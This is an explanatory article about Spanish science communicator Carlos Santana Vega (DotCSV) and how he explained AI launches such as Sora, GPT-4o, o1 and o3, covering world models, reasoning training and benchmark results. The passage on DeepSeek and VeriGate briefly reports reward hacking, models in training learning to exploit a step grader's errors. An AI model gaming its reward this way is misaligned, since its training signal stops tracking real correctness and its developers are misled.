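# Carlos Santana Vega (DotCSV) and his live coverage of frontier AI model launches

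## Who is Carlos Santana Vega, and how does he cover an AI launch?

Carlos Santana Vega (born 1992, Las Palmas de Gran Canaria) is a Spanish teacher and science communicator who explains artificial intelligence on the YouTube channel DotCSV. He started the channel in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released, and by October 2026 it had more than 900,000 followers. Part of his work is presenting new AI models to Spanish-speaking viewers soon after companies announce them. Most of these companies are American and present their models in English, so viewers who don't follow English well may get their first real explanation of a model from someone like him.

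Carlos Santana Vega earned degrees in computer engineering and business administration from the university in Las Palmas, then a master's in data science from the University of Helsinki, according to *Carlos Santana*, an interview in the newspaper Castellón Plaza (Górriz, 2026). In May 2022 he explained data science to the young readers of Jot Down Kids using a football team as an example. If the club has a record of every player's movements and every past match, the data scientist's job is to use it to work out which plays win.

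The channel's name, "Dot CSV", is how an English speaker reads .csv aloud, the ending of files that analysts often use for data, and C, S and V are also his initials. He told Jot Down Kids that he had thought of starting a channel about AI some years earlier but hesitated and dropped the idea, then returned to it in the summer of 2017 because interest in the field was growing fast. The channel's profile still carries its original statement of purpose, which Górriz quotes: outreach about AI "so that you understand how the next industrial revolution works".

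That 2022 interview also gives a fair idea of how he explains things. Asked how a machine learns to paint, he described generative adversarial networks, then a popular technique for making images, as a forger and a police officer. One network produces fakes, the other tries to spot them, and each improves in response to the other. Later, he said that machines were getting closer to writing text that nobody could tell from a person's. To demonstrate this, six months before ChatGPT was released, he invited readers to go back to the third question, because an AI had written his answer to it.

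### Outlets, audience and income

Carlos Santana Vega's main outlet is his YouTube channel, DotCSV. The description under his video on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, links to his second YouTube channel, NotCSV, his Patreon page, and his accounts on Twitch, Twitter (now X), Facebook and Instagram. Video Highlight's *GPT4o*, a page on a website that automatically summarises YouTube videos, reproduces that description in full.

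The fullest count of his followers across platforms is *Comunicadores de ciencia en diferentes plataformas* (2024), from the Universitat Jaume I in Castellón. It lists 636,000 subscribers on YouTube, 87,556 followers on Twitter, 42,781 on Instagram and 31,826 on Twitch, plus a Facebook page that had been inactive since 2021. The list is undated, but the university posted it in May 2024 and the counts may well be older, so the climb from 636,000 to more than 900,000 YouTube subscribers took at least two years and five months. The Twitch figure matters most for live coverage, and it is small, at about one follower for every twenty YouTube subscribers.

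He also reaches audiences outside his own channels. In November 2025 he was the guest on DaSCI's *Episode 51* (2025), a podcast that an Andalusian research institute recorded at a regional AI congress. On 12 November 2026 he gave the main lecture at a University of Murcia event for students and people in the digital industry. *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves* (2026), the university's own report, puts attendance at more than 300 and calls him one of the leading communicators on AI in Spanish. The university is not a neutral source on a speaker it hosted, but his subscriber numbers support that description.

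Santana's work brings in money in several ways. The description of his GPT-4o video opens with an offer from a sponsor, the web-hosting company Hostinger, which gives a discount to viewers who use his link and enter the code DOTCSV. Patreon lets followers pay a creator a small sum every month. In *Influencers de ciencia en Twitch*, a study of Spanish science communicators on Twitch, Buitrago and Torres Ortiz (2022) explain that viewers there can pay for voluntary subscriptions and give a virtual currency called "bits" during broadcasts. The GPT-4o description doesn't state how much the Hostinger deal is worth or how his income divides among these sources.

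Hostinger's sponsorship probably doesn't directly affect what Santana tells people about a model, since the company sells web hosting and has no obvious stake in whether viewers admire GPT-4o. It is more likely to put indirect pressure on him, because a sponsor pays for reach. Buitrago and Torres Ortiz argue that YouTube's rules and recommendation algorithm tend to favour short, controversial and purely entertaining videos, often with clickbait titles. Santana resists part of that by making long explanatory videos about new models. He resists it less in his titles, such as the one for his video on OpenAI's o1, where he promises, in capitals, a road to AIs with "superhuman reasoning".

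### The launches and their vocabulary

Most of the systems he presents are language models or grew out of them. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, and it can then write, answer questions and converse. Santana explained training to Górriz using the example of face recognition. Programmers used to work out the logic for recognising a face and write it into the program. With machine learning, the program learns from data to find the patterns that identify a face.

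A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at the time of its release, so models lose the label as better ones appear. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023. In December 2024, OpenAI engineer Kevin Alwell told users that o1 could handle heavy computational work that "previous frontier models" had struggled with. He was speaking in *Technical Success Office Hours (December 2024)* (2025), an online OpenAI session about the company's latest releases.

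Companies publish a new model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, to show that it beats an old one. News reports tend to repeat these comparisons. For example, Crouse (2024), in *OpenAI Recap*, introduced OpenAI's o3 as a model that outperformed o1 in tests of coding, mathematics, science and "conceptual reasoning".

The last term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. Santana described much the same idea to Jot Down Kids, using the older name "strong" AI. He said a program that has learned to sort dogs from cats will be very good at that but useless with dragons and dinosaurs, whereas one human brain learns in a lifetime to speak, cook and finish the day's Wordle. OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its staff use the term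 even in modest announcements. At the December 2024 session, James Hills, another OpenAI engineer, presented a telephone number for calling ChatGPT as an important step in sharing the benefits of AGI. Anyone explaining a launch live has to decide on the spot how much of this framing to pass on.

These are the launches that matter most for his coverage:

| Date | Model | What it was |
|---|---|---|
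| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI's chat program, built on a language model |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | A much more capable language model from OpenAI |
| December 2023 | Gemini | Google's multimodal models, which handle text, images and sound |
| February 2024 (first shown), December 2024 (open to paying users) | Sora | An OpenAI model that makes video from a written description |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | A single OpenAI model for text, images and sound |
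| September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full version) | o1 | OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers |
| 20 December 2024 (preview) | o3 | The successor to o1 |

The calendar was busier than it looks in the table. A timeline from the Universidad Nacional de Colombia lists GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, alongside an entry for the AI company Anthropic and its "constitutional" method of restraining a model with written rules. It lists version 5 of the image generator Midjourney on the next day. December 2024 was busier still. OpenAI announced something on each of twelve working days, from the opening of Sora and the preview of o3 to a better way to organize chats. Someone who covers launches for a general audience has to choose among these before anyone knows which will matter.

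### Live streams and edited analyses

Santana Vega comments on AI launches in real time in unedited live streams on YouTube or Twitch. He also prepares and edits analysis videos, which he publishes after the launch.

He can prepare more for an edited analysis than for a live stream. He can read the company's technical material, try the model if it is public, look at what others have found and then write an ordered explanation. The o1 video, whose title ends in "Análisis completo" ("complete analysis"), is of this kind. Video Highlight's *Camino a las IAs con RAZONAMIENTO SOBREHUMANO* outlines a planned argument that covers why the release counts as a new phase for OpenAI, then what reasoning is, then what earlier models lacked. When he streams a company's presentation, he sees each claim at the same moment as his viewers.

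If he misreads a graph while preparing a video, he can cut the mistake before anyone hears it. In a stream he can only correct himself aloud, and viewers who have already left miss the correction. But editing takes time, which is a reason to go live when there is a launch every few weeks. He seems to do much of the editing himself. The description of the GPT-4o video credits him with it, and in 2022 he told Jot Down Kids that the channel was very demanding and that he easily ended up giving it more hours than he should.

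The third difference is contact with viewers, where the stream has the advantage. Twitch viewers write in a chat while the broadcaster is talking, whereas comments on an edited video arrive too late to change it. Buitrago and Torres Ortiz describe streamers who talk to a camera for hours and respond to that chat, and they compare the science broadcasts to online classes. They cite a survey in which users stayed on Twitch for an average of an hour and forty minutes per visit, long enough for a streamer to explain an idea slowly and take questions on it. Their own analysis uses one stream from each of six Spanish science communicators, collected between December 2020 and May 2021. This is decent evidence about how the genre works, but it predates every launch in the table.

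There is much less evidence about Santana's own launch streams. A search found no recording or transcript of one, only machine summaries of three edited videos (on Sora, GPT-4o and o1), interviews, a podcast episode and reports of public events. These sources do not establish which of his channels carried which launch. Twitch is the obvious candidate because it is built for live broadcasting and he links to it under his videos, but a link shows only that the account exists. The description of the GPT-4o video lists NotCSV as his secondary channel, with no further detail. Buitrago and Torres Ortiz note that Twitch broadcasts are ephemeral, which may partly explain the lack of recordings.

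The machine summaries are a usable guide to a video's topics and their order, but a poor guide to his wording. For example, the "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni", but the summary of the GPT-4o video has "ovni", Spanish for UFO.

At the December 2024 session, Hills said that OpenAI streamed all of that month's presentations at 10 a.m. Pacific time, which is 19:00 in Madrid and 18:00 in Las Palmas. That is a good hour for a Spanish streamer, since people are home from work or school. An edited video on the same news could hardly appear before the next day unless its maker worked through the night.

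The programmer Simon Willison kept a minute-by-minute log of the last of these presentations, on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI previewed o3. At 10:17 (19:17 in Madrid), he described a demonstration in which the presenters asked the model to write a program to test o3-mini, the smaller version of o3. The program had to download GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions with four possible answers each. It then had to shuffle the answers to each question, put all the questions to o3-mini at its "low" reasoning-effort setting, and print the share it got right.

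Someone relaying this live in Spanish would have had to translate the request, say what GPQA is, and explain that shuffling the answers keeps a model from benefiting from their order, all while the presenters kept talking. The commentator would also have had to point out that OpenAI had picked the test, and couldn't have checked any of it by trying o3, because OpenAI was only previewing the model that day. An edited analysis can spend time on each of these points.

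It is unknown whether Santana streamed that evening, or how he divides a stream between translating, commenting, trying out a model and answering the chat. His edited videos and interviews are much better documented and cover several of the same models.

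## What did he tell viewers about ChatGPT, GPT-4, Gemini, Sora and GPT-4o?

Santana made edited analyses of Sora and GPT-4o, and an edited video discussing Gemini before its release. No stream or video of his about ChatGPT or GPT-4 was found.

The closest source on ChatGPT is *DeepCSV*, a directory entry on There's AI For That, which doesn't cover what he told viewers when ChatGPT came out. According to the entry, he made a custom version of ChatGPT that answers questions about deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) using the content of his videos. Followers can ask it how a type of network works or what he thinks about the future of work.

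### Gemini, before its release

Santana discussed Gemini while it was still an upcoming Google project with a code name, so before December 2023. He did so in a video that covers the history of AI in three stages. Gemini comes up only after about twenty minutes, according to the timestamps in ChatTube's *The Evolution of AI*, another automatic summary.

In his first stage, "Deep Learning 1.0", a network learned one task from examples labelled by hand. In the second, the computer generates its own exercises from unlabelled data, for instance by hiding the next word of a sentence and predicting it. GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out of this stage. The third stage replaces human examples with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. His example was AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go without studying human games. He also described robots that practise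 a skill in simulation before using it in the real world.

He suggested that Gemini could begin the move to the third stage, reinforcement learning, and expected a powerful multimodal model that might challenge OpenAI's. Gemini was multimodal, but the move to reinforcement learning came later than he suggested, and OpenAI's o1 made it famous. The summary isn't fully reliable on the stages, since at one point it assigns labelled data to the second, which contradicts its earlier description.

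At the end of the video he announced a second YouTube channel, presumably NotCSV, where he would try out AI tools and post more often. It would suit quick reactions to launches better than his main channel, though there is no record of which launches he covered there.

### How he explained Sora

OpenAI first showed Sora on 15 February 2024, the same day that Google announced Gemini 1.5. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Sora* (2024), a newsletter article from the next day, called Gemini 1.5 the more important release but was mainly about Sora. Santana also focused on Sora. According to Video Highlight's *SORA*, he ranked it above Lumiere, Google's video generator, in his edited analysis and said it had overshadowed Google's other work.

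He almost certainly couldn't try the model, because OpenAI had opened it only to safety testers and some artists, designers and film-makers. He had to work from the company's clips and technical report.

A minute of full high-definition video at 30 frames per second contains about 3.7 billion pixels, far too many for a model to handle one by one. OpenAI's technical report *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes how Sora avoids this. One network compresses the video in time, height and width. The system then cuts the compressed video into patches, blocks that each cover a small area of the picture for a short time. Sora uses patches the way GPT uses tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The system treats a still image as a video with a single frame.

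During Sora's training, the system adds random noise to the patches of a real video, and the network learns to predict the original patches from the noisy ones, with the help of a written caption. To generate a video once trained, the system lays out a grid of random patches, and the network removes the noise in many steps, following the user's prompt, until the grid holds a compressed video. A decoder then turns that into pixels. The size of the grid sets the length and shape of the video.

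Diffusion models, which generate by removing noise, were already common in 2024. Many used convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighbourhoods. Sora uses a transformer, the type of network behind GPT, which can relate any patch to any other, including one from several seconds earlier. Santana told viewers that this combination, called a diffusion transformer, removes noise better and keeps improving as the model gets bigger, which suits a company that spends heavily on computing power. OpenAI made the same case by generating the same clips at successive points in training, and they improve markedly.

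He then showed what else a model can do by removing noise, which still works when only part of the video is noise. To animate a picture, you use it as the first frame and fill the later frames with noise, which the model turns into frames that fit the picture. To extend a clip, you keep some of its frames and let the model generate the rest. The model can also join two clips by generating a transition between them. His example was a drone over the Colosseum that turns into a butterfly underwater. To change a video's style, you add only a little noise, so the model redraws the details but keeps the layout of the scene.

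OpenAI demonstrated all of these but named a method, the published technique SDEdit, only for the style changes. It said it was leaving out the details of the model and its implementation. Santana's account of the other tricks is therefore a reconstruction based on how diffusion models usually work. It is sensible, but it's unclear whether he told viewers that he was reconstructing.

### Sora as a world model

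His main point was that Sora could be a step toward more powerful AI. The video's description calls it "una pieza más" (one more piece) on that path because of what it implies for learning world models, which are internal representations that let a system predict how a scene or situation will develop.

Santana illustrated the idea with the example of someone looking for a lost object. The person has to run through events in their head, with some grasp of how things move and fall, to work out where it could be. He argued that a chatbot or robot will need the same ability and that Sora had learned part of it from video alone. He compared this with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, when models trained only to predict text turned out to have skills they had not been specifically trained for.

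As evidence, he pointed to reflections, cloth and fluids that behave roughly as they should, and to scenes that keep their shape as the camera moves. He said earlier generators had kept objects consistent partly by having less happen on screen. His best evidence was that Sora's clips work with NeRF and Gaussian splatting, two techniques that rebuild a 3D scene from flat images. If the geometry changed from frame to frame, the reconstruction would fail.

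He also told viewers about Sora's errors, such as walking figures whose legs get mixed up and objects that vanish. OpenAI also acknowledged errors on its launch page, available in Portuguese as *Criação de vídeo a partir de texto*. There it shows a plastic chair that fails to behave like a rigid object and wolf cubs that appear from nowhere, and warns that a bitten biscuit may show no bite mark.

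The world-simulator idea came from OpenAI, but Santana states it more boldly in his title than the company does in its technical report. He writes that Sora "is a world simulator", while OpenAI calls larger video models "a promising path" towards such simulators and says that Sora has numerous limitations as one. *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (2024), a paper by other researchers from the same month, argues that video generators could help machines to plan and could serve as simulated environments.

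### LeCun's objection, and Santana's response

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked the idea within about a week. He made two objections, and Santana's response works much better against the first.

The first is that realistic video is poor evidence of understanding. In a post that the headset maker VIVE reproduces on its blog, LeCun pointed out that there are many plausible videos and that a generator "merely needs to produce *one* sample to succeed". If the prompt asks for a glass falling off a table, the video can show it smashing or bouncing, and either may look fine. A robot about to push a real glass has to predict what that push will do.

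LeCun's second complaint is that generating video is wasteful. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Video-Generating AI Is “Doomed to Failure,” Says Meta’s Top AI Scientist* compares it to predicting a football's path from every material in the ball, when mass and velocity are enough. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* explains that LeCun accepted that generation works for text, because text has a limited number of symbols and a model can handle its uncertainty about the next one. He thought this became too hard with images and other sensory data. His alternative, V-JEPA, predicts the hidden parts of a video in a more abstract form, so it can ignore unpredictable details. Meta claimed that this made training 1.5 to 6 times more efficient.

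Santana covered LeCun's criticism and rival model, then turned to Minecraft. If a prompt mentions the game, Sora can produce footage of someone playing it. OpenAI described this as controlling the player and rendering the world at the same time. Because Sora generates the moves as well as their results, it can still produce any one plausible video, which is what LeCun was criticizing. The example shows that Sora has learned a lot about how Minecraft looks and moves, but not that it could predict the effect of a move someone else chose.

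Santana seems to have noticed this, because he went on to discuss interaction as a way to judge such a model and ended with a Google system that generates playable games. Video Highlight lists its name as "G", but it is almost certainly Genie, which Google DeepMind presented in February 2024. A person chooses an action, and Genie has to show what follows. This answers LeCun's first complaint, at least for simple games. It doesn't address the second, because the system still has to generate every frame.

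Later tests supported LeCun's view of the models of that period. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed (2026) gave models, including Sora, a single frame or three seconds of a real scene involving fluids, solid objects, light, heat or magnets. The models had to predict the next five seconds, so they could not invent just any plausible video. They showed a very limited understanding of physics, and the more realistic-looking ones did no better. The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right* reported that LeCun also led a study in which an AI system learned some basic physics from watching video without generating pixels.

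### Sora and world models in 2026

OpenAI released a more physically accurate successor to Sora in September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes the original Sora as "the GPT‑1 moment for video", an earlier stage than Santana's comparison with GPT-2 and GPT-3 might suggest.

OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, about sixteen months after opening it to paying users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora was using a lot of computing power that the company wanted for other things, and the research team was to continue working on world simulation for robotics. IT之家's *消息称OpenAI计划“复活”Sora* (2026), citing The Information, describes talks in October about handing Sora to a start-up that makes AI video technology for films.

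Interactive worlds have advanced well beyond Santana's examples. *No Game Engine Required* describes Oasis, a Minecraft-like game with no game engine, in which a model generates each frame from the player's keystrokes and mouse movements. *AI从「造图」卷到「造世界」，这次真有点科幻了。。。* (梦瑶, October 2026) describes a ByteDance system that creates a room from one sentence and lets the user fly around it on a paper plane. LeCun has left Meta and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which works on world models and his JEPA approach, according to Value the Markets' *Yann LeCun's Insights on Large Language Models and Artificial Intelligence*.

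Santana's advice to look past the video generator has held up, because OpenAI gave up the product but kept the research aim he had stressed. He and LeCun agreed that world models matter but disagreed over whether generating video is a good way to build one, and that question is still open.

### GPT-4o and the guess about Chameleon

Santana's main claim about GPT-4o is that it is OpenAI's big bet on multimodality, as he puts it in the title of his edited analysis. The description extends this claim to future models such as GPT-5.

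Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT used three models in sequence for spoken conversations. The first turned the user's speech into text, the second wrote a reply, and the third turned the reply into speech, so their delays added up. OpenAI put the average wait at 5.4 seconds with GPT-4 and about a third of a second with GPT-4o, which processes and generates audio directly.

The old chain also lost information, because the language model received only a transcript, and a transcript of "that's fine" is the same whether the speaker is cheerful or furious. Judging by Video Highlight, Santana emphasized this point. He discussed how GPT-4o could tell speakers apart by their voices and vary the emotion in its own voice, and he suggested that customer service departments might use it to judge a caller's mood.

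He explained that GPT-4o had no real video input and worked from a series of frames plus the sound. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *introduction to gpt4o*, supports this. It uses frames from a recording of a company event as input and warns that a summary made from frames alone will miss what the speaker talks about.

Much of what he showed was OpenAI's own demonstration material. According to the description, the full model would reach all users "próximamente" (soon), so he couldn't have tried everything he described. One demonstration fits his theme badly because it used a chain of separate models, the arrangement that GPT-4o was meant to replace. OpenAI used Sora to make a video of the 1889 Universal Exposition in Paris, GPT-4 to write a narration from selected frames, and Voice Engine to read it in a presenter's cloned voice.

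OpenAI had said that a single network handled text, images and sound, but had not explained how. To give viewers some idea, Santana used Chameleon, a model that Meta had described publicly the same month. Chameleon converts an image into a sequence of tokens, mixes them with text tokens, and then predicts the next token of either kind, as a language model does with text alone. Given a picture and an instruction to change it, the model continues the sequence with the tokens of a new picture. It can also write an article and illustrate it as it goes.

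From this he inferred that GPT-4o, too, generates everything token by token, unlike Sora, which cleans up a whole clip at once. This was an educated guess, because the design was secret at the time. OpenAI confirmed the general point in August 2024, when its safety documentation described GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before. The comparison was limited because Chameleon handled text and images but not sound, the feature that made GPT-4o feel new to most people.

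## How did he explain the reasoning models o1 and o3?

In an edited analysis, Santana presented o1 as the start of a second phase at OpenAI, in which the company would give its models time to think as well as making them bigger. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 reached the 89th percentile in competitive programming questions and would have placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifying exam for the country's Mathematical Olympiad.

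Judging by Video Highlight, he defined reasoning as the ability to turn thinking time into better results. Earlier GPT models lacked this ability, so they began answering immediately, however hard the question, and often got it wrong. An early remedy was to add "think step by step" to the prompt, so that the model would write out a chain of thought before its answer. This helps because a language model uses what it has already written to produce what comes next. If it has written that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to add the two to get 47 × 36.

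The definition suits a general audience, partly because researchers can measure what it describes. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o with R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%, while R1 wrote 8,793 and solved 61.8%. R1 also wrote more when problems were harder, with under 7,000 tokens on the easier ones and over 18,000 on the hardest.

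### Learning from reasoning that works

Santana used two papers, which he linked under the video, to explain how a company might train a model to reason. He said the first, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), had inspired OpenAI's approach. *STaR* starts with a language model, a large set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples. The model attempts every question and writes out its reasoning. The researchers keep the reasoning that ends in the right answer and train the original model on it. The improved model then tries the questions again, and the process repeats until its scores stop rising.

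With this loop alone, the model learns nothing from questions it can't solve, so the researchers give it the answer to those questions as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. One example asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The model is given the answer, "grocery cart", and has to explain why it is correct. The researchers then delete the hint from the training example, so that the model appears to have reached the answer unaided.

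They tried this on GPT-J, a small model even for 2022, with multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. It scored 36.6% when it had only seen worked examples, 60.0% after training on answers alone, and 72.5% after STaR. The last score nearly matched that of a version of GPT-3 about thirty times its size. On school mathematics problems, though, GPT-J reached only 10.7% with STaR, so the paper offered a method, but its results were still far short of o1's.

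Santana pointed out that bad reasoning can reach a right answer by luck, a weakness Zelikman and colleagues also acknowledge. Their everyday-knowledge questions had five options, so a guess is right about 20% of the time, and when it is, the loop trains the model on the bad reasoning that came before it.

### Marking every step

The second paper he discussed, from OpenAI, deals with that weakness by checking the reasoning itself. Santana compared this to a teacher who goes through a student's work in detail instead of just giving the exam a grade.

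*Let’s Verify Step by Step* (2023) compares two language models that grade solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The answer grader learned from solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. The step grader learned from about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. The human labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution, which kept their work manageable.

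The step grader estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution whose three steps get 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.34, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

For the main test, a third model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each grader chose the one it rated highest. The researchers also tried a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. They repeated the comparison on questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question.

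| Method of choosing | Competition-style problems solved | Recent exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Step grader | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Answer grader | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so the type of feedback may not fully explain the difference between them. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of feedback differed, using the large step grader in place of human labellers, and step grading did better again. This is good evidence for mathematics, but the paper doesn't establish how far it extends to other subjects.

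Santana had reason to connect the paper with o1. Hunter Lightman, its first author, appears in Sequoia Capital's interview about the model, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*. Giambattista Parascandolo, who is credited in the paper for help with a dataset, spoke in OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a talk by o1 researchers. But the overlap in staff doesn't establish that o1 used the paper's method, and the paper's main experiment only tested how well a grader chooses between finished solutions.

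### Choosing among many attempts

Santana suggested that a system could write 10 or even 100 chains of thought for one question, have a grader choose the best, and show the user only that one. The user would assume the model was thinking for longer, when it was comparing more options.

Sampling a model repeatedly can look very powerful. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time.

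Real gains are smaller for two reasons. First, the attempts aren't independent, because they come from the same model and share its weaknesses. A score of 30% on a whole test could mean that the model always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven, in which case ten attempts are no better than one. Second, the grader has to identify the successful attempt. If it picks at random, the score falls back to 30%.

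DeepSeek's results show both effects. On the 2024 AIME, the US qualifying exam, R1 got 79.8% with one attempt per problem. With 64 attempts, it found the right answer at least once on 90.0% of the problems, and a majority vote picked it out on 86.7%. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 79.8% chance of success, R1 would almost certainly have solved every problem at least once.

Many attempts by an ordinary model probably can't explain o1's performance either. Sixteen attempts by GPT-4o use more tokens than one by R1, yet Guo and colleagues found that voting over them hardly helped on the competition problems. On the AIME, 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to just 13.4%, while o1 got 79.2%. A good step grader would choose better than a vote, but it would have to close a very large gap. The researchers explain that separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas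 a model can correct its mistakes within a long chain.

### AlphaGo and the search tree

Santana's most ambitious comparison was with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which treats a game as a tree where each move branches into the possible replies. The program follows a promising branch, estimates how good the resulting position is, and uses that estimate to choose which branch to explore next.

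In Santana's version, the branches are steps of reasoning. To open a jar, for example, one branch might be to twist the lid and another to use a hammer. The system can follow one idea, abandon it and return to the point where it chose. A grader scores how promising the branches look, much as AlphaGo estimates its position. He suggested that with enough computing power, such a system could find strategies that no human had taught it.

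He asked whether ChatGPT really searched like this, and said much about o1 was unknown, including how it managed the length of its chains. His caution was justified, because OpenAI's statements support the comparison with AlphaGo's training but don't confirm the use of a search tree.

Sequoia Capital describes o1 as a merger of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers say in their talk that this training taught o1 to divide problems into smaller steps and correct errors. In a statement quoted in Primicias' *ChatGPT presenta o1, un modelo de inteligencia artificial*, OpenAI also said that o1 learns to try another approach when the current one fails. A model can do all of this within one chain of thought, by writing that an idea has failed and starting on another, so it doesn't need a separate program to keep track of a search tree.

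### What DeepSeek tried

DeepSeek published a full account of a comparable model in January 2025, four months after o1's preview. The company first trained a version called R1-Zero with almost no human guidance on how to reason. For each question, R1-Zero writes 16 answers. Simple rules reward an answer for a correct result and for following the required format. The training method then compares each answer's reward, *r*, with the rewards of the whole group:

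$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with no reward for format. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets *A* = +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

In the revised version of the paper, this alone raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its work and explore alternatives without being shown how. Its output also mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further training to produce R1.

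Of Santana's two papers, STaR therefore looks like the better guide to how reasoning models learn. Like R1-Zero, STaR evaluates a chain only by its final answer, and Zelikman and colleagues had already described their loop as approximating reinforcement learning. The main difference is that R1-Zero also learns from failed chains, which STaR discards.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tried step grading and gave up on it. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one was correct. They also found that a model in training learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. They did find step graders good at ranking finished answers, which is how *Let's Verify Step by Step* used them.

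Tree search failed for other reasons. A language model has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, but this could leave the model stuck with a mediocre solution. The search also needed a second model to estimate the value of each partial answer, and that model was hard to train. The researchers say their failures don't show that either method is incapable of producing a reasoning model.

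DeepSeek matched o1 on the AIME without the search tree that Santana had imagined. This makes his conjecture less likely, because a simpler method can reach the same score, but it doesn't show which method OpenAI used.

*PRO-Step* (2026) describes how later researchers replaced much of the human labelling with automatic estimates and built step graders that write out their reasons before judging a step. It applies such a grader to questions that require looking up documents. But *VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying mainly on step graders for rewards, because models learn to exploit their errors.

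### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Searches found no video, stream or interview in which Santana discusses o3, so his views on its results and on the AGI claims around them are unknown. He may still have covered it live.

o3's result on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, caused the most excitement. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

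OpenAI's o3 scored higher when it had more time to think, but the improvement was expensive. On a public set of 400 puzzles, the stronger setting scored 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for the cheaper one. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cheaper setting cost $6,677, or about $17 per puzzle. If the price rose in line with the computing, the stronger setting would have cost around $1.15 million.

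Goldman (2024) put the question "Is this AGI?" in the headline of *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* quotes a warning that the benchmark is "not an acid test for AGI". Santana's 2022 description of AGI also requires much more than skill at grid puzzles. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different version from the one tested.

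ARC Prize had announced a harder test, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported a score of 3% for o3. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, it scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

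The software around a model can matter even more than that. NVIDIA reported that its agent system, which manages a model's information, tools and recovery from errors, raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. A high score today may therefore reflect the system as much as the model's own reasoning.

### Thinking for hours or days

In his o1 analysis, Santana relayed a forecast from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the model. Brown wanted future versions to think for hours or days. Santana discussed which uses would be worth the cost, and expected the biggest benefits in fields such as engineering and research.

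Progress towards this was modest at first. In OpenAI's *Pensamiento con imágenes* (2025), published with the release of o3, the model takes 1 minute and 44 seconds to solve a maze. By September 2026, OpenAI was running AI systems for days. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They proved that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds.

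If every agent worked the whole time, the run packed 880,000 hours of machine work, or about a century, into under four days. This differs from one model thinking for a century, or even for 88 hours, because one model can build each step on the last, while 10,000 agents can try different approaches at once. The total running time also doesn't show how long any agent spent on a single line of thought. The run's length fits Brown's forecast, but its form is closer to Santana's picture of many attempts side by side.

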